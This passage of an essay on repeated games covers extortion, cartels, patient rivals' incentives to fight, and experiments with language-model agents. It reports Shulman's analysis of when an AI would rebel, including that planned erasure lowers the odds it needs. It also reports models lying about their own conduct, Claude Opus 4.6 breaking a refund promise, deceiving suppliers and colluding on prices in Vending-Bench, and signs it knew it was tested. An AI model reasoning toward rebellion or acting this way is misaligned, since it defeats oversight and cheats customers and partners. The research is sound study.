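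One such strategy cooperates 69% of the time after both players have cooperated, and 54% of the time after it has defected against a cooperator. Otherwise it defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these probabilities ensure that for every point the other player averages above 1, the extortioner averages three points above 1. Someone who always cooperates gets about 1.9 a round, while the extortioner gets about 3.7. Defecting would lower both players' scores. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that full cooperation is the victim's best reply and gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would.

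Extortion works badly between extortioners, who end up defecting against each other and getting a payoff of 1 each. Biologists therefore doubted that it would survive evolution. The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed that generous strategies can do better in evolving populations. A generous player also ties the two payoffs together, but never gets more than the opponent and encourages a return to full cooperation. *The Art of War* reports Adami and Hintze's finding that strategies of Press and Dyson's type are generally unstable in evolution, but can succeed if players can identify their opponents and adjust their play accordingly.

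That exception matters for rulers. Extortioners do badly in evolution because, as they become common, they mostly meet one another. A ruler instead meets subjects, who are easy to identify and never get to extort him in return. A secure ruler can also refuse to change his strategy, or adapt more slowly than his subjects. Extortion can also succeed under either of these conditions, according to the summary of the theory in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014).

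Axelrod's tournaments, which Hall relied on, also look less conclusive than they once did. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well in every environment.

Hilbe and colleagues tested how people respond to extortion. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. Against all four programs, students would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round. Jung, Oh and colleagues have since tested language models against the same programs in *SODE* (2026).

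The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs, but in only 34.2% with extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned 19 to 21 cents a round, more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned about 24 cents. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous ones. For every cent a student gave up by refusing to cooperate, a strongly extortionate program lost about 2.6 cents.

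This supports the optimists, because a selfish player who knew how people react to unfairness would have chosen to be generous. But in another experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite. A preprint on the same finding, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that Hilbe's students may have had too little opportunity to learn that cooperation benefited them. Hilbe and colleagues had considered this explanation and countered that the generous programs were just as complicated, yet students learned to cooperate with them. Both could be right, since people may resist extortion at first and give in once they see that resisting changes nothing. If so, a long relationship favors the extortioner.

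Unequal power also makes extortion more profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could have another member replaced. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for people with the same power who didn't extort, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. People chose whether to extort, so some may have done it because their partners were unusually compliant. Still, the threat of replacement made it harder for partners to punish an extortioner by refusing to cooperate than it was for Hilbe's students. A large selectorate lets a leader pay his supporters less for a similar reason.

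D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated, even though they earned less than generous players until they received a €10 bonus. A ruler who has to stay ahead of rivals may be in a similar position, since he can gain from being richer than they are even if he is poorer than he could have been.

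### Cooperation among insiders

Cooperation in a repeated game benefits the players, but it can harm people outside the game. The standard example in economics is a cartel, in which firms agree to keep prices high and their customers pay more.

Suppose two firms can make a product for 20 a unit, and customers will buy 100 − p units at a price of p. If the firms compete on price, the price falls to 20 and they make no profit. If they both charge 60, they sell 40 units in total and share a profit of 1,600. Customers lose 2,400 because they pay more and buy less, so the firms gain only two-thirds of what customers lose.

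Either firm could undercut the other slightly and take almost the whole 1,600 for one period, but the price would then fall to 20 for good. Keeping to the agreement is worth 800/(1 − δ), so it holds if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. With n firms, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten firms. The more patient the firms are, the larger the cartel they can sustain. Trust, foresight and reliable punishment, which make cooperation possible, are what customers should fear here. (Pricing algorithms may be able to reach similar outcomes without any human agreement.)

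Cartels can still fail. A firm may be able to cut its price secretly, and high profits attract new firms that aren't part of the cartel. Firms also don't automatically find the arrangement that suits them best. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that economists often assume they do, but that the laboratory evidence contradicts this.

The same reasoning applies to people who rule by force, but their cooperation can help or harm their subjects. If the ten bandits who shared a valley could watch one another, they could agree to steal less and punish anyone who took too much, which would leave the farmers better off. But if ten lords have been competing for farmers by offering lower rents, they can all charge more once they agree to send back one another's runaways. Cooperation among rulers helps their subjects when the rulers would otherwise destroy what the subjects produce, and hurts them when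 the rulers would otherwise compete for their labor.

People may prefer leaders who drive hard bargains with outsiders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, several subgroups had to reach a shared target together. Subjects elected representatives who got the other subgroups to make up for the shortfall in their own subgroup's contributions.

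### What could lead to a fair division

Patient players can sustain many divisions, so something other than patience must determine which one they settle on. It may be a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect it. An even split is an obvious candidate, which may partly explain why it was so common in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Agranov and colleagues found that even small differences in patience also helped people coordinate, by making it clear who should get the better payoff first. A difference in rank or an old custom could likewise lead people to coordinate on an unequal division because they all expect it.

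Some bargaining models do lead to an equal split. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher increases the risk that talks will break down. Two identical players split the pie evenly, but if one is more averse to risk, that player gets less. People close to starvation have good reason to avoid risks, so in this model too, those who most need an agreement get the least.

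Norms of fairness are more promising, because people who will refuse an unfair offer at their own expense are harder to exploit. Suppose farmers could be made to accept 11 out of 100 if they had no such norm, but everyone knows they will refuse anything below 40. A selfish ruler who needs their work will offer 40. The students in Hilbe's experiment protected themselves in a similar way, and a ruler with a long horizon has more reason to take such a norm seriously. He also has more reason to weaken it, for example by teaching people that their low share is natural or deserved. And people who refuse unfair offers when they stand to lose a few euros may not do so when the ruler might burn their village.

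Evolutionary models of bargaining suggest how a norm of equal shares could arise without anyone planning it. Suppose people meet in pairs to divide 100, and each asks for a third, a half or two-thirds. If their demands add up to more than 100, neither gets anything. Over time, people copy the demands that have earned the most. Once everyone asks for half, anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets less, so equal division is stable. A population in which half the people ask for two-thirds and half ask for a third is also stable, but it wastes a third of what people could have had, because two greedy people who meet get nothing and two modest people who meet leave a third unclaimed.

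Now suppose the people in each pair come from two groups that can recognize each other, such as lords and peasants. If lords always ask for two-thirds and peasants always ask for a third, nothing goes to waste. A peasant who asks for half gets nothing, and a lord who asks for half gives up income. Equal division would be just as stable, but it no longer has the advantage of wasting less. The evolutionary case for fairness is therefore strongest when people can't tell in advance who will be in the stronger position, and weakest when the same group always is.

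Reputation could also reward fairness, since a ruler known to keep his word will find it easier to borrow, recruit and make treaties. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) surveys models and emphasizes that cooperation depends on what people know about one another and on which rewards and punishments they can use. A ruler who controls the news, or who no longer needs lenders and recruits, has less to lose from a bad reputation.

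A ruler may also want a reputation for something other than fairness. Fudenberg and Maskin studied long games with a known end, in which each of two players thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational. This gives players a reason to build a reputation, but almost any division that leaves both above their fallbacks can result, depending on the kind of irrationality they suspect. A ruler who crushes the first village that asks for lower taxes may lose money there but recover it from all the villages that are then afraid to ask, and he has more years to recover it if he expects to rule longer.

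## When a longer future makes fighting for permanent advantage worthwhile

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of retaliation can keep players cooperating because a player who is cheated can always retaliate. But the loser of a war may have no army or land left to retaliate with. In that case, caring more about the future makes victory more valuable without making punishment a stronger deterrent.

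Suppose two rivals contest a prize of 100 in every period, and each spends 20 on arms. If they settle, they split the prize and each keeps 30. If either attacks, the fighting destroys half of this period's prize, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes what is left, then gets the full 100 in every later period without needing arms. The loser gets nothing from then on. For each side, settling is worth

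30/(1 − δ),

while fighting is worth

½ × 50 − 20 + ½ × 100 × δ/(1 − δ) = 5 + 50δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.5, settling is worth 60 and fighting 55, but at δ = 0.9, settling is worth 300 and fighting 455. Fighting is worth more than settling once δ exceeds about 0.56, even if neither side hates the other or misjudges its strength. During peace the two sides together spend 40 on arms every period, whereas war causes a single loss of 50.

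A patient agent in this position wants a stable environment, as the optimists say, and it can get one by eliminating its rival. If no new challenger appears, the resulting order is peaceful and wastes nothing on arms, but one side has everything.

### Why patient rivals arm and fight

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that rivals can waste more on conflict when they value the future more. In their model, waste also rises with the rivals' initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is. They did not separate building weapons from using them. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) did, in a model with a fixed number of periods. War's rewards can compound in that model because a side that does better than its opponent today is stronger tomorrow. Rivals who settle divide today's prize but give up the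 chance of a lasting advantage.

In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, McBride and Skaperdas (2005) extended the argument to rivals who may face each other indefinitely. In their model, war requires that the rivals cannot make binding long-term agreements about arms and that fighting changes their future strength in a way that settling does not.

The illustration held arms spending fixed. When rivals in the model can choose how much to spend, they spend more as they become more patient, because there is more to win. If war destroys half of one period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending. With arms as effective as the model allows, the threshold for war in the illustration falls from 0.56 to about 0.44.

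These results become unrealistic when δ is high. At δ = 0.9, each side would want to spend about 237 a period on arms to contest a prize of 100, and few rivals could pay for that. McBride and Skaperdas accept that a shortage of money may prevent some wars, but point out that rebel groups have raised funds by selling rights to minerals they did not yet control. They also consider conflicts in which one side must win several battles to eliminate the other. Total victory then takes longer and costs more, so peace is possible in more cases but never guaranteed.

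Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average. By then each side should have a good idea of the other's strength, so overconfidence is a poor explanation for continued fighting. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the prospect of lasting dominance keeps such wars going, and that it also helps explain why the First World War continued after the trenches produced a stalemate. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since leaders who expected to lose office if they ended the war without gains would also have kept fighting.

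### A laboratory test

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the theory in a controlled experiment with 72 people, nearly all undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two people competed for 100 points a round. At the start, each chose whether to "split" or "flip" for the whole match.

If both participants split, each received half of the 100-point prize minus a 30-point fee representing arms, for a net 20 points a round. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random and destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize. After paying the fee, the winner earned 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. The winner then received all 100 points in any later round. Participants knew the chance of another round before they chose, and they changed partners after every match.

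| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future made people more cooperative in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, but it had the opposite effect here. Settlement nearly disappeared because a single flip was enough to start a conflict. Still, five of the 72 participants never flipped, even when flipping would have nearly doubled their expected points. Some of them may have disliked the risk or the unequal result.

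The experimenters set the payoffs, and a loss cost participants less than a dollar. Participants also had no way to agree to disarm. The experiment supports the claim that people fight more when conquest is permanent and the future is long, but it doesn't show how many real disputes have this structure.

### Lasting damage and lost trade

A war does more harm if the damage lasts or if the winner loses something that only the rival could provide. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, fighting destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues object that this treats a fistfight as if it were as destructive as a battle with tanks. They had 108 people at George Mason University each buy up to five units of arms and then decide whether to fight over a prize of 100, with a 75% chance of another round.

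When fighting always destroyed 10 of the prize, participants chose conflict 72.4% of the time. When it destroyed 10 for every unit of arms the two sides had bought, they chose conflict 37.5% of the time. People in this second group bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60. The difference therefore reflects how much more a fight destroyed. Tripling the price of arms raised the second group's rate of conflict to 55%, because people bought fewer weapons, which made a fight less destructive, and each weapon added more to the expense of maintaining an armed peace.

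The damage in this experiment was also permanent, which matters especially to a patient agent. Suppose war in the original illustration halved the prize forever. The winner would get 50 a period, and an even chance of that is worth only 25, compared with 30 from settling, so no amount of patience would make fighting worthwhile. But if war permanently destroyed only 20 of the prize, an even chance at the remaining 80 would be worth 40, and fighting would pay once δ exceeded 0.5. Very patient rivals would keep the peace only if war permanently destroyed at least as much as the 40 they spend on arms. In Smith and colleagues' model, more rounds still make cooperation less likely, although the effect levels off quickly.

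Trade can have a similar effect, because a country that destroys its trading partner permanently loses the gains from trade. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that arm and then either fight or negotiate a division of their resources. Each makes a different good, and the gains from trade are larger when the goods are less alike. If the goods differ enough, peace is stable however unequal the countries are, even if war destroys nothing. Two fairly equal countries may not even need to arm. In the illustration, if trade added 20 a period to each side's income, each would get 50 from settling, and neither would gain by fighting at any δ.

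When the goods are similar and war is only moderately destructive, peace holds in the model only if the countries are sufficiently unequal. Evenly matched countries spend more on arms, so each would save more by eliminating the other. A much smaller country can't afford enough arms to have much hope of winning, and its larger neighbor can keep the peace cheaply. The resulting peace isn't fair, since the countries divide resources according to their arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos still find that peace is more stable when countries discount the future heavily.

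### Agreements between patient rivals

If both rivals in the illustration disarmed, each would get 50 a period, which is better than armed peace and, at every δ, better than war. McBride and Skaperdas attribute war to the lack of anyone who could enforce an agreement to disarm. They expect people who value the future to invest more in courts and other institutions that could enforce one, which supports the optimists' view.

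But without enforcement, patience makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Suppose one side secretly kept its 20 in arms and was certain to defeat its unarmed rival. Even if the attack destroyed half of that period's prize, attacking would be worthwhile whenever δ exceeded about 0.29. The defeated rival can't retaliate, so a patient cheat expects to enjoy the gains indefinitely.

AI systems might be able to make more reliable agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AIs could let one another inspect copies of themselves, which might reveal a plan to cheat. But the ability to make binding commitments also creates a danger. Two AIs might each commit in advance to accept only a narrow range of settlements and to punish anything else. If their ranges don't overlap, the AIs end up in a conflict neither wanted.

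Even when rivals can enforce an agreement, they first have to choose its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each holding out until the other gives in, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can break the deal. A longer future makes more deals enforceable, but it also encourages the states to hold out while bargaining, because the terms they agree on will last.

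Suppose the states could share 100 a year as either 60–40 or 40–60, and each loses 10 a year until one concedes. If they don't settle immediately, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of two years when they discount the future at 10% a year, and 20 years when they discount it at 1%. Once they hold out, neither can expect to do better than if it had conceded at once, because the losses from waiting cancel out, on average, the gain from the better deal.

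This result depends partly on limiting the states to two possible deals. Rubinstein's bargainers, who can propose any division and know each other's patience, settle immediately. Fearon replies that leaders may find it very hard to build support at home for each new offer. His model also produces delays when each state is unsure how much the other is losing. He argues that the model may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories that consider only enforcement.

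Fearon also finds that two equally powerful states can enforce an even division more easily than a lopsided one, for the same reason as Ann and Ben. This gives patient equals a reason to share fairly. It helps a weak state much less, because such a state loses more when cooperation fails and will therefore accept worse terms.

### When the odds are uneven

The original illustration gave both sides an even chance. Suppose instead that an agent gets 30 a period from a settlement and would win a war with probability q. The other numbers stay the same. Fighting pays only if q is above a break-even level that depends on the agent's patience:

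| Discount factor, δ | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 30% |

A more patient agent will fight at worse odds, but however patient it is, it won't fight with less than a 30% chance of winning. A very patient agent gives little weight to the damage done in a single period, so it mainly compares its chance of winning the whole prize with the share it already has.

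By the same reasoning, an agent that could become unrivaled is very hard to satisfy. With a 95% chance of winning and δ = 0.99, it would need about 94 of the 100 available each period to prefer a settlement to war. The weaker side might avoid war by giving up nearly everything, but that settlement would meet neither test of fairness unless the weaker side's fallback were close to nothing.

An agent whose strength is growing also has reason to cooperate for now and fight later. Its rivals may then want to attack while they can still win, as people might revolt before a ruler finishes automating his army. McBride and Skaperdas note that in earlier models by Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell, such a shift in power can cause war even when neither side spends anything on arms.

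The break-even odds rise if defeat is worse than merely losing the prize, or if extra resources are worth less and less to the agent. If an agent values four times the resources only twice as much, it would need about a 55% chance of winning to give up a secure 30 for a chance at 100, even if it were extremely patient.

The agent needs a lower chance of winning to justify fighting if peace is the more dangerous option. In the table, the agent has the same horizon whether it settles or wins. Suppose instead that its δ would be 0.99 after a victory, but under peace it also faces a 10% chance each period that someone will shut it down. Peace is then worth only about 275, and the required chance of winning drops from 30% to 3%.

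### Shulman's analysis of AI rebellion

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Omohundro's argument about the pursuit of resources is most alarming when an AI is certain to win. Shulman argues that a weaker AI is less dangerous both because it is less likely to succeed if it rebels and because it has less reason to rebel.

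The AI's decision depends on the value it places on cooperation (C), successful rebellion (S) and failed rebellion (F). It gains by rebelling if its chance of success is greater than

(C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose an AI values losing a fight for permanent advantage at 0 and winning it at 100. If cooperation is worth 30, fighting is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning is above 30%. If its developers plan to erase it next month, cooperation may be worth only 1, and a chance just above 1% is enough. An AI that could use only 20 units of resources, and got 19 of them by cooperating, would need a chance above 95%.

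Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the risk if people can't build reliably safe AI systems. They could build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, as in the last example. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a potentially threatening AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

Both suggestions depend on the AI's goals. If an AI wants as many resources as possible, and controlling everything would be worth a million times what people could offer it, it would gain by rebelling at any odds better than about one in a million. Poor odds would do very little to deter such an AI unless failing was also much worse for it than not rebelling.

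People could also stop honoring their commitments to an AI once it could no longer rebel, the same problem that kept rulers from accepting a pension in return for reform. The longer the AI's horizon, the more the value of cooperating would depend on whether the AI trusted people to keep their promises for decades after they could safely break them.

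## How AI agents behave when the game is long

Shulman's analysis assumes an AI that weighs its options correctly. Researchers can now observe how AI systems actually behave by having language models play many of the games described above at different lengths. In most of these experiments, the horizon is only stated in the prompt. The model has no future at stake, so the results show how it reasons about a long game rather than how patient it is.

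### A reminder about the total score

Jung and colleagues had five small open models play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against two extortionate and two generous programs, the same kinds that Hilbe's students had faced. Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. The researchers subtracted each model's cooperation rate with the extortionate programs from its rate with the generous ones. A large gap means the model rewards generosity and resists exploitation.

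The reasoning model Qwen3-8B had a gap of 53 percentage points, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 33. The third reasoning model, Olmo, and the chat model Gemma barely distinguished between the programs. The other chat model, Llama, cooperated slightly more with the programs that exploited it.

Qwen's written reasoning explains many of its defections. Qwen would call the chance that the other player cooperates p, then calculate that cooperating earns 3p points on average while defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. That is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the other player will respond in the next one. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total score, Qwen's gap rose from 53 points to 80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous programs. Llama's gap hardly changed, from −12 to −10. The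 paper describes this as an effect on reasoning models, but Qwen was the only reasoning model that received the reminder.

The original prompt already included the game's length and an instruction to maximize total score. The reminder therefore corrected a mistake in planning rather than making the future longer or more valuable. The mistake was much like the one Hall's chess programs made when they took a pawn and lost the queen. This supports Hall's claim that looking further ahead can make an agent more cooperative, at least when the other player can reward and punish it.

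Jung and colleagues also had the models play single rounds with strangers. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by about 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in chat models. When nobody would find out, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect reputation than against those with a slightly worse one, possibly because the most trustworthy strangers seemed the easiest to exploit.

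### Changing the chance of another round

A more direct test varies δ, the chance of another round, as in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that in earlier studies GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, unlike people, barely responded to δ.

Results from 2025 were mixed. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, 77% when the chance was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. Theory predicts that last drop. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, sustaining cooperation requires a chance of another round (δ) of at least 0.5, and here it was only 0.25. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, most often when the game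 was most likely to end.

Strategies that scored well in these tournaments gained more players in the next phase. In the shortest games, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers may be partly due to luck.

The clearest evidence that models respond to the horizon comes from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their game, one agent can pay 1 to give another agent 5. The two never meet again, but the giver becomes a receiver in the next round, with a new partner. In one version, receivers can also tell the whole group how they were treated. An agent that pays 1 now to protect its reputation may receive 5 next round, so giving can be worthwhile if δ is at least 0.2. The researchers told every agent to pursue its own interest. The table shows how often each model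 gave:

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.99, no gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 36% |

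The first two models behave almost exactly as the theory says a selfish player could. They give when the future matters enough and others will hear about it, and keep their money otherwise. The last column matters most for the optimists' argument. Six of the eight models were as patient as an agent can reasonably be, but they gave only when gossip let others hold their conduct against them.

The agents' prompts also described the game's equilibria, which gave them some help. When Zhu and colleagues removed this information at δ = 0.99, the first two models still always gave, but Kimi gave 46% of the time. Foresight didn't make every model honest. In a version where givers could also report on themselves, Qwen3-235B never gave but often claimed that it had, reasoning that a lie might build a false reputation before anyone had a record to check.

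Newer models also cooperate more when a game is repeated, but the effect of the game's length is less clear. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. In a single round, all the recent models almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), average payoffs rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round.

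Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made no difference in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because all the tested values were already high enough to support cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperation can last once the chance of another round reaches 50%, and even a player who thinks the other is as likely as not to always defect should cooperate once it reaches about 67%. It is harder to explain why a lower chance of another round went with more cooperation in games where partners changed every round and players could see one another's records.

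Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. When games were repeated, payoffs rose to 0.99, because models that cooperated with each other did well and the rest lost users. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hall's prediction that competition between AI societies would favor those with sound morals. The result depends on repetition, since the same process lowered payoffs to 0.02 in single games. Before any switching, contracts that enforced payments between players worked better than repetition, with average payoffs reaching 0.80.

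GPT-5.2 is a useful comparison because Anwar and Georgalos had it play against people in games with an 80% chance of another round. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and almost never defected first, although it punished defection for longer than people did. The two studies used different payoffs and instructions, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5.2 cooperates partly because the game will continue.

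In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models played the same way whether or not the game had a fixed end, while a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when there was no fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. Even this model did not defect in a known last round. The paper concludes that the larger model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not reasoning backward from the end.

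### Habit or calculation

A model might cooperate because it expects to gain later or because its training made it cooperative. A known last round helps separate these reasons, since a player has nothing to gain from cooperating in that round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models games that included ten-round dilemmas with an announced end.

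Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still did so in 57% of final rounds. Some of its decline may be retaliation, since it rarely cooperated with a player that had just defected, and its opponents were fixed programs, some of which always defect.

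For most of the game, Gemini and Claude could look equally trustworthy. Gemini stopped cooperating when cooperation no longer benefited it, as the instrumental argument implies. Future benefits can't explain why Claude cooperated in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude's training led it to value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may just not have reasoned backward from the final round. The leading models also played each opponent only once per game, so their individual percentages are imprecise.

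How a company trains its models seems to affect cooperation at least as much as the horizon does. In the same games, Anthropic's four most capable models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. These unannounced changes are larger than many of the effects of changing the horizon. Researchers therefore can't attribute a model's cooperation to patience unless the model also stops cooperating when the future no longer matters.

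Details of the prompt can mislead researchers too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier reading of its own results, in which models seemed irrational for cooperating 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a game with a known end. The researchers had never told the models when the game would end, so cooperating could have been rational.

### Sharing a common resource

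A cheat in the Prisoner's Dilemma harms one partner, who can retaliate, while a cheat in a shared fishery harms everyone a little, including itself. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) simulated such a fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. They can fish forever if each takes 10 tons a month, but if each takes 20, the lake is empty after a month.

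Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested failed to find the sustainable plan, though any group with an interest in next month should find it. Even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers traced many of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. These models are now old, and newer ones may plan much better. But the prompt that helped raised a moral question as well as a practical one. A purely selfish agent would consider what happens if it alone takes more, and it might find that it gains.

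*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies groups in which agents lose nothing by helping others. When the number of rounds rose from 10 to 30, most models ended up with a more equal division of revenue. The model o3 also completed over five times as many tasks in three times as many rounds, apparently because it had time to recover from early confusion.

The more equal division could simply be the result of luck evening out over time, rather than evidence that long horizons favor fairness. If each agent's income in every round depended only on independent luck, tripling the number of rounds would reduce inequality in total income by about 40%, even if no agent behaved more fairly. And since agents lost nothing by helping, the experiment doesn't test whether they would give up anything to share.

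### Prices and the people who pay them

Companies already use software to set prices, so AI agents could end up running cartels. The standard demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned by trial and error to charge well above the competitive price.

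The pricing algorithms kept prices high the way a human cartel does. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both earned less for a while before prices climbed back. An algorithm that gave next period's profit nearly as much weight as today's therefore lost more from the price war than it gained from the extra sales. When the researchers greatly reduced the weight on future profit, most of the gain from collusion disappeared. Customers paid the higher prices, but the algorithms were learning to maximize a measure that did not include customers' losses.

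Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They asked agents based on GPT-4 to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Pairs of agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt affected how far above. Some agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. GPT-4 is an old model, but the incentive it responded to hasn't changed, and a better planner should identify it at least as well. In a market like this, foresight protects the sellers' profits, whereas Waser and Hall hoped it would protect others.

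Customers do better when they can affect a seller's future. Zhu and colleagues simulated a market in which six sellers could secretly save money by supplying low-quality goods to six buyers. Sellers running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied high quality 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% of the time with them. Buyers' average gain per round rose from 1.06 to 2.93, and sellers' earnings rose from 1.06 to 1.91. The sellers were equally patient with and without reviews. Reviews helped because buyers could warn one another and switch sellers, but switching is of little use if every seller charges the same high price.

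### A simulated year in business

Longer simulations give an agent more ways to make money, including dishonest ones. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, a language model runs a vending machine business. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' emails. Early models often failed because they lost track of what they were doing, for example by misreading a delivery date and never recovering. In a later competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

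In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the test, described how Claude Opus 4.6 ran its business. The instructions told it to do whatever it took to have the most money after a simulated year. It did very well financially. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and invented rival quotes to get better terms. In the competitive version, it persuaded the other models to charge the same prices. It also sent a rival to expensive suppliers while keeping the good ones to itself, and sold stock at a large markup to a competitor that had run out.

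The same model kept cooperating in most final rounds of Affonso's dilemmas. The business simulation lasted much longer, but it also gave the model a more aggressive instruction and many chances to cheat people who, unlike a tit-for-tat player, could do little to retaliate, such as customers owed a few dollars. The model's dealings with rivals fit the theory better, since it cooperated on prices, where they could retaliate, and misled them about suppliers, where they might never find out.

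Andon Labs also found signs that Claude knew it was in a simulation. Believing that its customers are imaginary may make a model more willing to cheat them, and suspecting that its developers are watching may make it behave better, so neither bad nor good behavior in such a test can be attributed to the length of the game. The simulation's fixed end also matters, because a business that closes after a year has less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects to stay open.

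### Changing what the agents want

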